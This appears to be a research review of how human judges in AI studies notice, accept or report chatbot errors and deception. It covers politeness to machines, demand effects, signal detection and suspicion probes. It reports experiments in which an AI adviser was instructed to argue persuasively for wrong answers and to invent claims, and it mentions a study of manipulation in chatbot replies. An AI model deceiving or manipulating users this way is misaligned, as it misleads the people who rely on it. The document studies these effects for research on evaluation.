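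People also ask for clarification less often when they are only chatting. Dideriksen, Fusaroli and colleagues (2019), in *Contextualizing Conversational Strategies*, recorded 39 Danish pairs talking freely and solving problems together. Requests for repair made up 2.8% of utterances in free conversation and 5.4% in the joint tasks. Because the same people took part in both, the difference can't be due to some people being more tactful than others. When chatting, they may have had less trouble to notice, noticed less of it, or let it pass more often.

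### What this means for a judge chatting with an AI

A judge who chats freely with an AI is more like the students discussing Oprah than the pairs matching shapes, since nothing goes wrong if the judge misunderstands. We can therefore reasonably expect the judge to miss many errors, including some that look obvious in the transcript.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a rough comparison of missing an error and noticing it without objecting in *Is That Clear?*. They had 180 people check an AI assistant's plans for everyday decisions. Two of every three plans broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be installed within one week. People marked what they wanted changed and wrote requests to the assistant. At the end, the researchers pointed out each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it, telling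 them that the answer would not affect their pay.

People said they had noticed the error in 162 of the 360 faulty plans, suspected something in 84 and noticed nothing in 114. They named the error in their request 72% of the time when they had noticed it, but almost never when they had only suspected something. They left the error unmentioned in about 238 plans, and they said they had noticed it in only about 45 of these, or a fifth.

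If the answers are accurate, at most that fifth kept quiet out of politeness, since some of them may have noticed the error and not minded it. But the researchers asked after revealing the errors, when some people may have claimed to have noticed errors they had missed and others may have forgotten noticing them. The experiment also invited people to ask for changes. In a free chat without that invitation, more of those who notice an error may say nothing.

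Factual errors may be even harder to catch. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, six of 21 people identified a broken requirement, and only one identified a claim that contradicted the assistant's own sources. Judges in deception studies usually face factual errors, and often have no sources to check.

Even a judge who takes in every word may not see a problem. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulation in chatbot replies, some people were so intent on getting an answer that they paid little attention to how the chatbot gave it. Others thought its agreeableness was normal for a chatbot, so they had no objection to hold back.

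Chat logs do not show how often users notice a problem and say nothing. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used AI models to classify 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. In 79% of the conversations where something went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. But 63% of all the conversations ended after one request and one reply, with no reaction from the user. Among longer conversations where something went wrong, the user gave no overt sign in about 50%. Users who gave no sign may have missed the problem, believed a false answer, or noticed and gone elsewhere.

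## Whether people are polite to machines or to the researcher

Judges who notice an error and say nothing may be sparing someone's feelings, but in a study of an AI system it isn't obvious whose. If they believe their partner is a person, they have a clear reason to be tactful. They might also be polite out of habit to a partner they know is a machine. Whether the partner is a person or a machine, they might be thinking of the feelings of the people who built the system or are running the study.

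Moving the questions from the machine to another screen helps if judges are being polite to the machine, but it changes nothing if they are being polite to the researcher.

### Rating a computer on the same computer

The claim that people are polite to computers comes largely from experiments that Clifford Nass and colleagues ran with Stanford University students in the 1990s. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) starts from people's habit of giving more positive and less varied answers when interviewers ask about themselves than when a third party asks the same question. For example, a student might tell a teacher that a dull lesson was useful but tell a friend the truth. If people extend this habit to computers, they should rate a computer more kindly when that computer itself asks for the rating.

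In the experiment, a computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and then gave a multiple-choice test. It gave everyone a score of 8 out of 12. It also displayed praise for its own teaching, so that the polite answer would be obvious. The students then rated the sessions on adjectives such as "helpful" and "fair". One group gave its ratings on the same computer, another on an identical computer elsewhere and a third on paper.

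The ratings averaged 5.6 on a favourability index when students gave them on the same computer and 4.5 when they used a different one. Ratings also varied less between students on the same computer, as expected if people were giving the polite answer. However, each group had only ten students. An experiment that small can detect only a very large effect, so it probably overestimates any effect it finds.

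The same researchers were responsible for the program and the study in both groups, so a wish to please them should have raised both averages equally. The gap between the groups therefore measures politeness to the machine, and the experiment cannot detect politeness to the researcher. If every student had added a point to spare the researchers' feelings, the gap would still have been 1.1.

Nass and colleagues concluded that people apply social rules to machines automatically, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. This idea, called "Computers Are Social Actors", has guided research on chatbots and robots ever since. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), a paper on dialogue between people and AI, still presents it as established.

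### The replication

Heyselaar (2023) published the first direct replication, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Heyselaar followed the original scripts but left out the paper questionnaire. This time the average rating was 5.7 on both the same computer and the different one, and the ratings varied about equally in the two groups.

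This result rules out a difference anywhere near as large as the original one, which was well over a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's ratings spread). It is still compatible with people being kinder to the computer in front of them by up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

Heyselaar thinks that people used to be polite to computers and stopped when the novelty wore off. In the early 1990s, the students used computers mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught and praised was new to them. Novelty seems to matter in other cases too. In one study Heyselaar cites, people who talked to the same chatbot over three weeks liked it less with each conversation. If Heyselaar is right, people might be polite to current chatbots for a while and then stop.

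The evidence for a general rule is weaker. Heyselaar lists later experiments that found social responses to new devices but not to familiar ones, yet the familiar ones include a text-based chatbot from 2003, which few people could have been used to. A simpler explanation is that the original experiment greatly overestimated a small effect or found one by chance. A single replication three decades later cannot establish whether the effect faded or never existed.

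Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers are connected. If participants thought the first computer could see the ratings they gave on the second, they may have been polite on both. The average of 5.7 fits this explanation, since it is closer to the original "polite" score than to the "candid" one. But Dutch students in 2022 may have liked the tutoring more than American students did, or used the scale differently. Heyselaar also could not get the original model of computer. She recommends that later studies measure what participants assume about the machines.

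### Robots, smart speakers and chatbots

A plain desktop computer may not be humanlike enough to make people polite. An experiment at the Bundeswehr University Munich tested the same idea with Pepper, a humanoid robot that gestures as it talks. Pepper chatted with each of 107 students for a minute and a half while a hidden operator chose its lines. It asked about their favourite colour and mentioned a plan to paint the laboratory glitter-pink. Then either Pepper, a different robot or a tablet computer asked the student to rate Pepper and the conversation.

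Students rated Pepper's likability and the conversation on a five-point scale. Likability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked for the ratings itself, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet did. The conversation averaged 4.16, 4.13 and 4.36, in the same order. Students did not give reliably higher ratings on either measure when Pepper asked, and both averages were highest with the tablet.

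This was a fairly easy test of tact, because the students seem to have enjoyed the conversation and may have had little criticism to hold back. The researchers had designed the study to detect a medium to large effect, and estimated afterwards that they would have needed 222 students to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology. Students in all three groups also gave their ratings aloud, so anyone worried about what a researcher might hear had the same reason to be careful with the tablet as with the robot. When the researchers asked how much they had thought about "the human behind the machine", the students' average answer was 3.3 out of 5.

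Results for other devices are mixed. In one experiment, people rated a smartphone no more favourably when they answered on that phone than on another one the researchers supplied, but they rated it more harshly when they answered on their own phone. In *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022), participants in a 100-person experiment rated a smart speaker more favourably when they answered on the speaker itself than on a separate computer. They may have been polite to the machine, or, because people usually talk to a smart speaker and type on a computer, they may have softened criticism they had to say out loud, whoever was listening.

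As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of this test that uses a chatbot built on a large language model. In such a test, the chatbot would ask half the judges to rate it in the chat window, and the other half would rate it on an independent form. Until somebody runs one, claims that judges inflate their ratings out of politeness to the chatbot rest on studies of older, simpler machines.

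Recent research on politeness to AI mostly does not address whether people are being polite to the machine or to the researcher. *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,684 participants on how politeness develops in conversations with AI and with people. According to TWICE's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants*, more than 55% of about 1,000 American and British respondents said they consistently use polite language with AI. Such surveys cover wording, but someone can say "please" to a chatbot and still give it a low rating.

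A chatbot's manner may have more effect on how people present themselves. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a paper about AI interviewers, notes that people tend to be more forthcoming about sensitive topics in automated surveys than with a human interviewer. It also cites Rhim and colleagues, who found that people disclosed more to a more conversational chatbot but also gave slightly more answers that made them look good. So a judge who feels no need to spare a chatbot's feelings may still want to make a good impression when the chatbot is conversational.

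### When people think the partner is human

People behave quite differently when they believe they are talking to a person, even if the words on the screen are the same. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had 130 students discuss how to survive a plane crash in the desert. Each student ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a litre of water, by usefulness, and then discussed them one by one with a partner. Some students thought the partner was a student next door and others thought it was a computer program, but everyone received replies from the same set of scripts.

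Students who believed their partner was human wrote longer comments, averaging 35 words against 28. They also made more remarks about the relationship and not just the task, 11.9 per conversation against 2.8. These included compliments, explicit agreement ("Agreed") and concessions ("I should have put it a little higher, I know"). The students rated both kinds of partner as equally expert, so those who conceded to the "human" probably weren't just deferring to greater expertise.

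Students also gave the supposed human more advice and orders, so their behaviour wasn't all politeness. Half the scripts were bossy ("Put it higher"), and assertive students who thought these came from a person made nearly three hostile remarks each on average, compared with fewer than one among students who got the same lines from a supposed computer. Believing that a partner is human therefore gives judges more reason both to be tactful and to take offence. A judge who mistakes an overbearing chatbot for a person may be more likely to challenge its errors than one who knows it is a chatbot.

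The experiment also doesn't show how many students meant it when they typed "Agreed". They ranked the items again on their own after the discussion, but the paper doesn't report whether those rankings had moved towards the partner's. If they hadn't, the students would seem to have just gone along with the partner.

In a similar comparison with interviewers, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people did more to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer they believed to be human than one they believed to be a computer. Like Corti and Gillespie's finding on repair, both results suggest that people put less into a conversation with a machine, including less flattery, less argument and fewer questions. Judges who know that their partner is an AI may care less about sparing its feelings but also less about correcting it, so counting their objections does not measure their politeness.

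### Pleasing the researcher

A judge who is willing to criticise a chatbot may still not want to disappoint the person who built it. Participants pick up clues about a study's purpose from its instructions, its procedure and the researcher's manner. The psychologist Martin Orne called these clues demand characteristics in 1959. *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* distinguishes them from demand effects, the changes they cause in a study's results.

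A demand effect can be a form of politeness, as when a judge praises a chatbot to spare its maker's feelings. But participants can also have motives unrelated to politeness. Many hope the study will succeed and try to supply useful data, while a few resent the researcher and try to prove the hypothesis wrong.

In *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how strongly people favour a researcher's own product. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, some of them students at an elite scientific institute and the rest drivers of auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis). In the first experiment, an interviewer showed 200 of the men the same music video on two identical phones and said that one phone used her new video player. She asked which looked better, if either. Her phone was preferred by 103 men and the other by 41, while 56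 saw no difference. Men with a preference were about 2.5 times as likely to choose her phone as the other.

In the second experiment, one video was visibly worse, with a blurrier picture and half as many frames per second. In most interviews, the interviewer said the worse video was hers. The table shows the rickshaw drivers' answers in both experiments, with 50 drivers in each row.

| Videos | Interviewer | Preferred her video | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
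|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Foreign, with a translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Identical | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Hers was worse | Foreign, with a translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Hers was worse | Local | 18 | 29 | 3 |

When neither video was linked to the interviewer, only 4 of another 50 drivers chose the worse one. Even among the students, 10 of 50 chose the worse video when a foreign interviewer said it was hers, compared with 1 of 50 when she didn't.

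With identical videos, the drivers were five times as likely to prefer the foreign interviewer's phone as the other one. This doesn't show that the interviewer's being foreign mattered, because the local interviewer translated for the foreign one, so these drivers faced two researchers. The difference between the foreign and local interviewers could also have been due to chance when the videos were identical, and it was only just statistically significant when one video was worse.

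Dell and colleagues don't think the men were hiding their real opinions. Many gave detailed reasons, and one student praised the frame rate of one video even though the two were identical. They may well have been sincere, since people who hear that a player is new can expect a better picture and then see one. But the men gave their reasons to the interviewer who had asked for their preference, and anyone who chose her phone out of kindness would have needed to give a reason too. One man asked her not to be cross if his honest opinion "wasn't the right one". A second, private question from somebody with no stake in either phone could have helped separate sincere preferences from kind ones.

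AI researchers create much the same situation if they introduce a chatbot as "our new assistant" and then ask what people think of it. Calling it "an assistant" would remove one clue that the researchers made it, though participants may still guess.

### Answers without the experience

Removing the interviewer doesn't solve the problem, because what people believe about a study can change what they do as well as what they say. Iarygina and colleagues (2024), in *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, told participants in a typing study that they were testing a "research-based" keyboard. People who believed this performed better and reported a better experience. Even an objective measure such as typing performance can therefore mislead.

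Their second experiment concerned a virtual reality illusion in which a virtual body feels like one's own. They ran it as a thought experiment, with a design that made the hypothesis easy to guess. Participants gave answers that supported the hypothesis even though they had not experienced the illusion.

The same could happen in a humanlikeness study. If a questionnaire asks "How much did it feel like talking to a person?", a judge who didn't feel that way at all could still guess that the researchers hope for a high number and give one. Demand effects could also inflate measured persuasion. Researchers can estimate these effects by asking people who never used the system to predict the answers.

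### What each motive predicts

When judges know they are typing to an AI, the evidence suggests that politeness to the researcher is a bigger concern than politeness to the machine. When they believe their partner is a person, tact towards that partner is also a serious possibility. The table shows how each motive should affect the answers. It includes the wish to help the researcher, which can look just like politeness even when it isn't.

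| Motive | Judge knows the partner is an AI | Judge believes the partner is human |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing a partner who has feelings | No effect | More agreement and milder verdicts, especially if the partner will see them |
| Being polite to machines out of habit | Kinder ratings when the AI itself asks for them than when an independent form does | No separate effect, since the judge is already treating the partner as a person |
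| Sparing the people who built the system | Kinder ratings wherever the question appears, more so if the researcher calls the system "ours" | No effect on ratings of the partner until the judge learns that it was an AI |
| Protecting the judge's own face | Reluctance to admit that a machine was convincing | Reluctance to admit having been taken in or talked round by a person |
| Helping the researcher | Whatever answer the judge thinks a study of AI needs, favourable or not | Whatever answer the judge thinks a study of human conversation needs |

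## Deciding and admitting that one was deceived

A judge who suspects that a chatbot said something false has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accuse it, and then whether to tell the researcher. Telling the researcher may mean admitting that one believed the claim at first. Politeness could affect both the decision and the admission, but so could caution, lack of evidence and fear of spoiling the study.

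### How much evidence an accusation takes

People who try to detect lies tend to believe too much. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of lie-detection experiments with more than 24,000 judges in total. On average, judges correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Overall, they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

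The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this leaning with truth-default theory. According to the theory, people normally assume that what they hear is honest, without considering the alternative. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction, a clash with known facts or a warning from someone else. Even then, they need further evidence before they conclude that the speaker is lying. The idea began with a 1990 experiment in which Levine tried to make people suspicious, but even the most suspicious group still leaned towards belief. Levine considers the habit sensible because most of what people tell each other is honest, though it leaves them open to the occasional lie.

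The psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan pointed to a more social reason, which she called accusatory reluctance. Calling somebody a liar is rude, and a false accusation can damage both the relationship and the accuser's reputation, so people may keep their doubts to themselves. This is close to politeness as defined here, since holding back protects face. A truth default is not politeness, because the judge believes the statement and has no doubts to hold back.

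Many of the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review watched recordings of strangers who would never learn the verdict. These judges had little reason to be tactful but still leaned towards believing the strangers, so tact probably explains little of that bias in those experiments. Tact may matter more for a judge who has just spent ten minutes chatting with the speaker.

Alicia von Schenk and colleagues (2024) studied how a lie-detection algorithm's predictions affect people's willingness to accuse others of lying. About 2,000 people read strangers' descriptions of their weekend plans, half of which were false. Without help, they called only 19% of the descriptions false. The researchers had also trained an algorithm that was right about two-thirds of the time. When judges automatically saw a prediction of "false", about 40% of them made the accusation. When judges could choose whether to see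 the prediction, only about a third asked for it, but those who then saw "false" made the accusation about 85% of the time.

The algorithm may have made judges more willing to accuse, because they could blame it if they accused somebody wrongly. But it was also better than they were at spotting false descriptions, so even a judge with no social worries had reason to follow it. The people who asked for its verdict had presumably already decided to use it. The experiment shows that accusation rates can change a great deal, but not how much the original rate of 19% was due to reluctance and how much to a lack of evidence.

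### Telling accuracy apart from readiness to accuse

A count of accusations depends both on how well judges can tell true claims from false ones and on how readily they accuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from research on radar, gives a separate number for each. It starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of false claims that judges call false, and the false alarm rate is the share of true claims that they call false. The formulas are:

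d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5, z(31%) is about −0.5 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is 0 when judges cannot tell true claims from false ones and rises as they get better at it. The criterion, c, is 0 when judges lean neither way, positive when they need a lot of evidence before accusing, and negative when they accuse readily.

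Suppose that two groups of judges each assess 100 false and 100 true claims by a chatbot.

| Group | False claims called false | True claims called false | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 | 31 | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 | −[0.5 + (−0.5)] / 2 = 0 |
| B | 50 | 16 | 0 − (−1.0) = 1.0 | −[0 + (−1.0)] / 2 = 0.5 |

Group A makes 100 accusations and group B makes 66. The groups are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but group B needs more evidence before it accuses. A researcher who looked only at the false claims would conclude that the chatbot fooled group B much more often, because group B accepted 50 of them and group A accepted 31. If Bond and DePaulo's averages came from a single group, its d' would be about 0.2 and its c about 0.2, which would mean that its judges had very little ability to tell lies from truth and a mild reluctance to accuse.

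A high c does not show why the threshold is high. The judges in group B may not want to be rude to the chatbot or its makers. They may also think that chatbots rarely get things wrong, worry about looking foolish if they object to a true claim, or assume that the researcher hopes for a good result. The formula uses only the judges' answers, so it does not show whether they privately believed the claims they did not object to.

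To find out why the threshold, c, is high, a researcher has to change one possible reason at a time. If tact towards the chatbot raises c, then c should fall when judges know the chatbot will never see their answers. If judges think false claims are rare, c should fall when they learn that half the claims are false. Neither change should affect d' much.

Calculating d' and c also requires a false alarm rate, so researchers have to include true claims or ordinary conversations as well as planted errors. In Galantucci and Roberts's crossed-chat experiment, 62% of the people whose chats were crossed reported it, and 30% of the control group wrongly reported a crossing. These rates give a d' of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.1. Both figures are rough because the groups were small, but they don't suggest that people were particularly reluctant to report something odd.

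### Keeping quiet about a study's secret

Psychologists who mislead participants usually ask them at the end whether they suspected anything. These questions, called suspicion probes, resemble the ones AI researchers ask after a deception study. Psychologists have tested the probes by secretly telling participants about the deception beforehand.

Martin Orne, who introduced the idea of demand characteristics, gave a reason to expect dishonest answers. Participants who have seen through a study may keep quiet because they want their data to count and know that admitting it could make the data useless. Experimenters have little reason to press them, because an admission would mean discarding the data and finding another participant. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". It can look like politeness even when neither side is concerned with sparing anyone embarrassment.

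Several experiments suggest that participants often hide what they know. In 1973, Newberry had a confederate tell people about a study before they took part in it. Depending on the conditions, 30% to 80% later denied having heard anything, and more admitted it on a questionnaire than to the experimenter in person. Taylor and Shepperd's *Probing Suspicion Among Participants in Deception Research* (1996) describes participants who discussed the feedback they had received and worked out that it was false. None admitted this when an experimenter asked. In an experiment by Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini, a confederate gave participants the answer to a task, and only 1 of 81 admitted it. Doing so would have meant confessing to something close to cheating, so these participants had an unusually strong reason to deny it.

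Blackhart's team ran a larger experiment in 2012 with 624 psychology students. On the way in, half of them met a supposed fellow student who said that the study was a trick and that the scores it gave people were made up. The researchers later asked everyone whether they had known anything about the study beforehand, and rated the answers from 1 (admitted nothing) to 5 (admitted everything). The students who had been tipped off averaged 1.2 and the others 1.1. When the researchers explained the deception and asked again, the average rose to 1.6 for the students who had been tipped off and stayed at 1.1 for the others.

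By then, an admission could no longer give away the secret, so fear of revealing it can't fully explain the low scores. Some students may still have been protecting the person who told them, or worrying about their course credit. Others may not have registered a stranger's remark in a corridor.

In a follow-up with 139 students, the researchers made a stronger appeal for honesty and had everyone answer alone at a computer for at least five minutes. This time, 36 of the 69 students who had heard the secret clearly showed that they knew or suspected what was going on, but few admitted that somebody had told them. Offering extra course credit for naming the study's purpose made students more likely to reveal their suspicions and less likely to admit having been told.

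Students in these experiments were more willing to say "I thought it was a trick" than "Somebody told me". A judge who reports a false claim in an AI study doesn't have to expose an informant or admit to breaking a rule, so judges probably conceal less than these students did. They may still hesitate to admit that the chatbot deceived them, but none of the experiments tested this.

The researchers also asked 456 students what would influence whether they told an experimenter about their suspicions. The most common concern was ruining the study (44%), followed by losing credit or payment (39%), getting somebody else into trouble (35%), getting into trouble themselves (31%) and looking like a fool (26%). Students mentioned hurting somebody's feelings only among the other reasons they wrote in. The situations were imaginary, so the answers show what students think would matter to them, and students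 who worry about looking foolish may not want to admit it. Still, the answers give little support to the idea that people conceal suspicion mainly out of politeness.

People could also claim more suspicion than they had. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* describes a 1967 study by Stricker and colleagues in which participants who admitted suspecting a deception had conformed less to other people's unreasonable opinions, so their behaviour fitted what they said. In several other experiments, participants who reported suspicion behaved as if the deception had worked. They may have realised only afterwards that they had been tricked, and then overstated how much they suspected at the time. The preprint *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* found no evidence for that explanation, so the mismatch between reports and behaviour remains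 unexplained. According to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, nobody has systematically validated suspicion probes.

### Following advice that is always wrong

Researchers can learn more by comparing what judges say about a system with whether they follow its advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 difficult two-option questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

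In the first four conversations, the AI adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The researchers told the adviser to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, so when it talked someone into a wrong answer, it deceived them in the strict sense rather than merely misleading them.

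The experiments differed in the following ways:

- In Experiment 1, 123 students found out the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had been unsure about.
- In Experiment 2, 128 students did the same without finding out the correct answers.
- In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly decided which of 420 students got this feedback. The fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly and with about 95% confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. About half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer.
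- In Experiment 4, 263 adults received advice from either an AI or another participant, and all of them got feedback. The fifth question was one they had felt confident about, rightly or wrongly.

The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question, depending on how accurate it had been on the first four.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
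|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3 | AI, hint only | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3 | AI, hint only | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When people got feedback, they relied less on an AI that had been wrong. Without it, the AI's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance. Even with feedback, 61% of the students in Experiment 1 followed an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row. But they were unsure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people that unsure would have switched by chance. Of the confident students who had seen the AI fail four times,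 only 21% followed it, which was not reliably more than chance.

People trusted the AI from the start. In Experiment 4, they adopted its answer in 83% of first conversations where it disagreed with them, although the instructions had warned that it might be wrong. A good record raised this rate only slightly, if at all, while a mixed record lowered it. Truth-default theory would predict this if people presume that machines are honest, as they do with other people.

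The students who got no feedback could still partly tell when the AI was wrong. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. However, those who had heard four wrong answers were no less likely to follow it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. People seem to need more evidence to decide that a speaker can't be trusted than to decide that one of its claims is false.

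People's final ratings did not always match their behavior. In Experiment 1, most students followed the always-wrong AI's advice, but then rated their likelihood of following it in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. In Experiment 2, students rated the always-wrong AI as wrong more often than the always-right AI (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but had followed both equally often. In Experiment 3, students without feedback rated the always-wrong AI as less persuasive than the always-right AI, although it had persuaded at least as many of them.

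Many people criticised the AI but still took its advice. If they had been trying to be nice to it, they would probably have rated it kindly and kept their own answers. One likely reason they followed it is that they had to choose an answer even when they had no better guide, and nobody paid them to get it right. Someone who knows an adviser is unreliable may still accept a convincing argument on a question they can't work out alone.

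### Mistaken, or told to mislead

Jones and colleagues also asked people why the adviser might have been wrong. One question was how likely it was that the adviser "made errors or had incorrect information". Another was how likely it was that it "was intentionally instructed to argue for an incorrect answer". In Experiment 1, the average ratings out of 7 were:

| AI's record | Wrong how often? | Made errors? | Instructed to mislead? |
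|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Right half the time | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Always wrong | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

People could tell that the bad advisers were often wrong, but thought it equally likely that the advisers were mistaken or had been instructed to deceive. Jones and colleagues conclude that people were poor at distinguishing ignorance from malice. Someone who mistakes deliberate deception for an honest error may not be careful enough next time.

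People showed little charity in their ratings. They rated instruction at 5.9 out of 7 for the always-wrong AI, slightly above error, so most of them were quite willing to suspect a trick. Charitable judges would have put the wrong answers down to error and rated instruction low. The question made suspicion easy to express, because it put the blame on whoever gave the instructions, presumably the researchers. It could also have suggested a trick to people who had not thought of one.

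Lack of evidence is a better explanation. A wrong answer looks much the same whether the speaker is confused or following orders. Four wrong answers in a row should arouse some suspicion, since somebody guessing between two options would get all four wrong only once in 16 attempts. But the questions were full of popular misconceptions, and students had been confidently wrong about half of the ones they discussed. An adviser that shared those misconceptions could plausibly have got all four wrong.

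People also rated the two explanations, error and instruction, on separate scales, so high ratings for both may have meant "it was one or the other" or "it was probably both". Asking them to divide 100 points between the two would have been clearer.

The results of the other experiments were inconsistent. In Experiment 2, students thought the always-wrong AI was less likely to have made errors than the AI that was right half the time, but no more likely to have been instructed to mislead. In Experiment 3, students without feedback thought the always-wrong AI was more likely to have been instructed to mislead than the always-right one. They may have noticed a difference in how it argued, because the AI used less mathematics and more phrases such as "I get why you'd think that, but" when it had to defend a wrong answer.

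Researchers could test for charity directly by showing half the judges that the AI gives the correct answer when asked neutrally. Those judges would have good evidence that its wrong answers were not mistakes. If they still attributed those answers to error, charity would be a more likely explanation than a lack of evidence.

### Human and AI advisers

If people adopt an adviser's answer to be polite, they should do so more often when they think the adviser is a person. The results of Experiment 4 fit poorly with simple politeness. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of all conversations and with human advisers in 65%. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with them, the figures were 83% and 50%.

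However, this test is weaker than it looks, because nobody told people what kind of adviser they had. Of those with an AI adviser, 94% recognised it as one, but 53% of those with a human adviser also thought it was an AI. So about half of the "human" group didn't think there was a person whose feelings they might spare. A fairer test is to compare, among people with human advisers, those who recognised them as human with those who took them for AIs. The two groups adopted the adviser's final answer about equally often (51% and 47%), but with only about 60 people in each, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

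The AI was probably more persuasive because it argued better. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. Human advisers sometimes invented bad reasons even for correct answers, such as one adviser's claim that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". Such advisers may have gained little from a good record because their explanations undermined it.

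One finding suggests a social influence. When the AI complimented people's reasoning in its first message, their odds of adopting its answer were about 2.5 times as high. They may have felt awkward about contradicting it right after a compliment, or the compliment may have made them more receptive. The researchers did not assign compliments at random, so the people who received them may already have been easier to convince, although the analysis allowed for how they opened the conversation. Compliments can't have been essential, because the model in Experiment 4 used them in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the earlier model on the same questions, and still outperformed the human advisers.

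### Judging one's own change of mind

Judges can only admit to an influence they are aware of. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, studied how well people notice shifts of opinion during a conversation. They recruited 266 people and gave each a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that began by arguing against their view. Others did the same with a chatbot that also had personal information about them. A control group read a single statement of the opposing view and could look things up online.

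People barely changed their minds, but on a five-point scale the standard chatbot's position moved by 1.2 points on average and the personalised one's by 1.5, mostly towards the person's view. The gap between person and chatbot shrank by nearly half the length of the scale. People also rated how similar the two positions had been at the start and at the end, and their ratings changed by only about a third of the length of the similarity scale. The two scales were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to have underestimated how much closer the positions had become.

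Jiang and colleagues describe this as a misperception of the AI's influence. But it shows only that people underestimated how far they and the chatbot had converged, and most of that convergence came from shifts in the chatbot's position. People could fail to notice the chatbot's shift toward their view and still know whether they had changed their own minds.

In the same study, participants could mark individual messages as persuasive. Among the 73 people whose opinions changed, messages that told a personal story were the most likely to be marked, at 50%. But messages that asked people to think about real organisations or sources were the most likely to come just before a change of position, at 83%. People may not have known what was moving them, or they may have marked messages they liked. One participant called a message persuasive and then argued for their original view more firmly.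 An AI model labelled the message types, and a human reviewer's check put its accuracy at 73%.

Even an honest judge may be unable to say how far a chatbot changed their mind, because that depends on what they would have thought without the conversation. In this study, people's opinions moved by an average of 0.87 points after they talked to the standard chatbot, 0.93 after they talked to the personalised one and 0.75 in the control group. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Somebody whose rating moved by one point after a conversation might truthfully report that they had changed their mind, but most of that change could have happened anyway. Somebody who reports no influence could also be wrong, since their opinion might have drifted the other way without the conversation.

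## Deciding whether the partner is human

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and then says whether it was a person or a machine. In Turing's own three-party version, the judge questions a person and a machine at the same time and has to say which is which. Many researchers use a simpler two-party version, in which the judge has one partner and answers "human" or "machine".

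These judges know they may be talking to a machine, so they have more reason for suspicion than someone who hears the Einstein myth in a friendly chat. Politeness could still help the machine pass as human in two ways. During the conversation, a judge who treats the partner as a person may leave strange replies unchallenged and avoid questions that sound like an interrogation, and so gather little evidence. Afterwards, the judge may hesitate to call the partner a machine in case it was a person, which raises the criterion, c.

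### How judges fill in for the machine

The sociologist Harry Collins has argued since about 1990 that people constantly make up for what computers lack. Someone who sees 6.9999996 on an old pocket calculator reads it as 7 and credits the calculator with the right answer. A judge who gets a garbled reply does much the same by interpreting it in a way that makes sense. Collins called this "repair", a looser use of the term than in conversation analysis, because the judge repairs the reply privately and nobody mentions a problem. If he is right, a machine can pass as a competent speaker while the judge supplies much of the competence. Collins therefore wanted tests in which the machine has to do the repair, for example by correcting a badly spelt passage that any fluent reader could follow.

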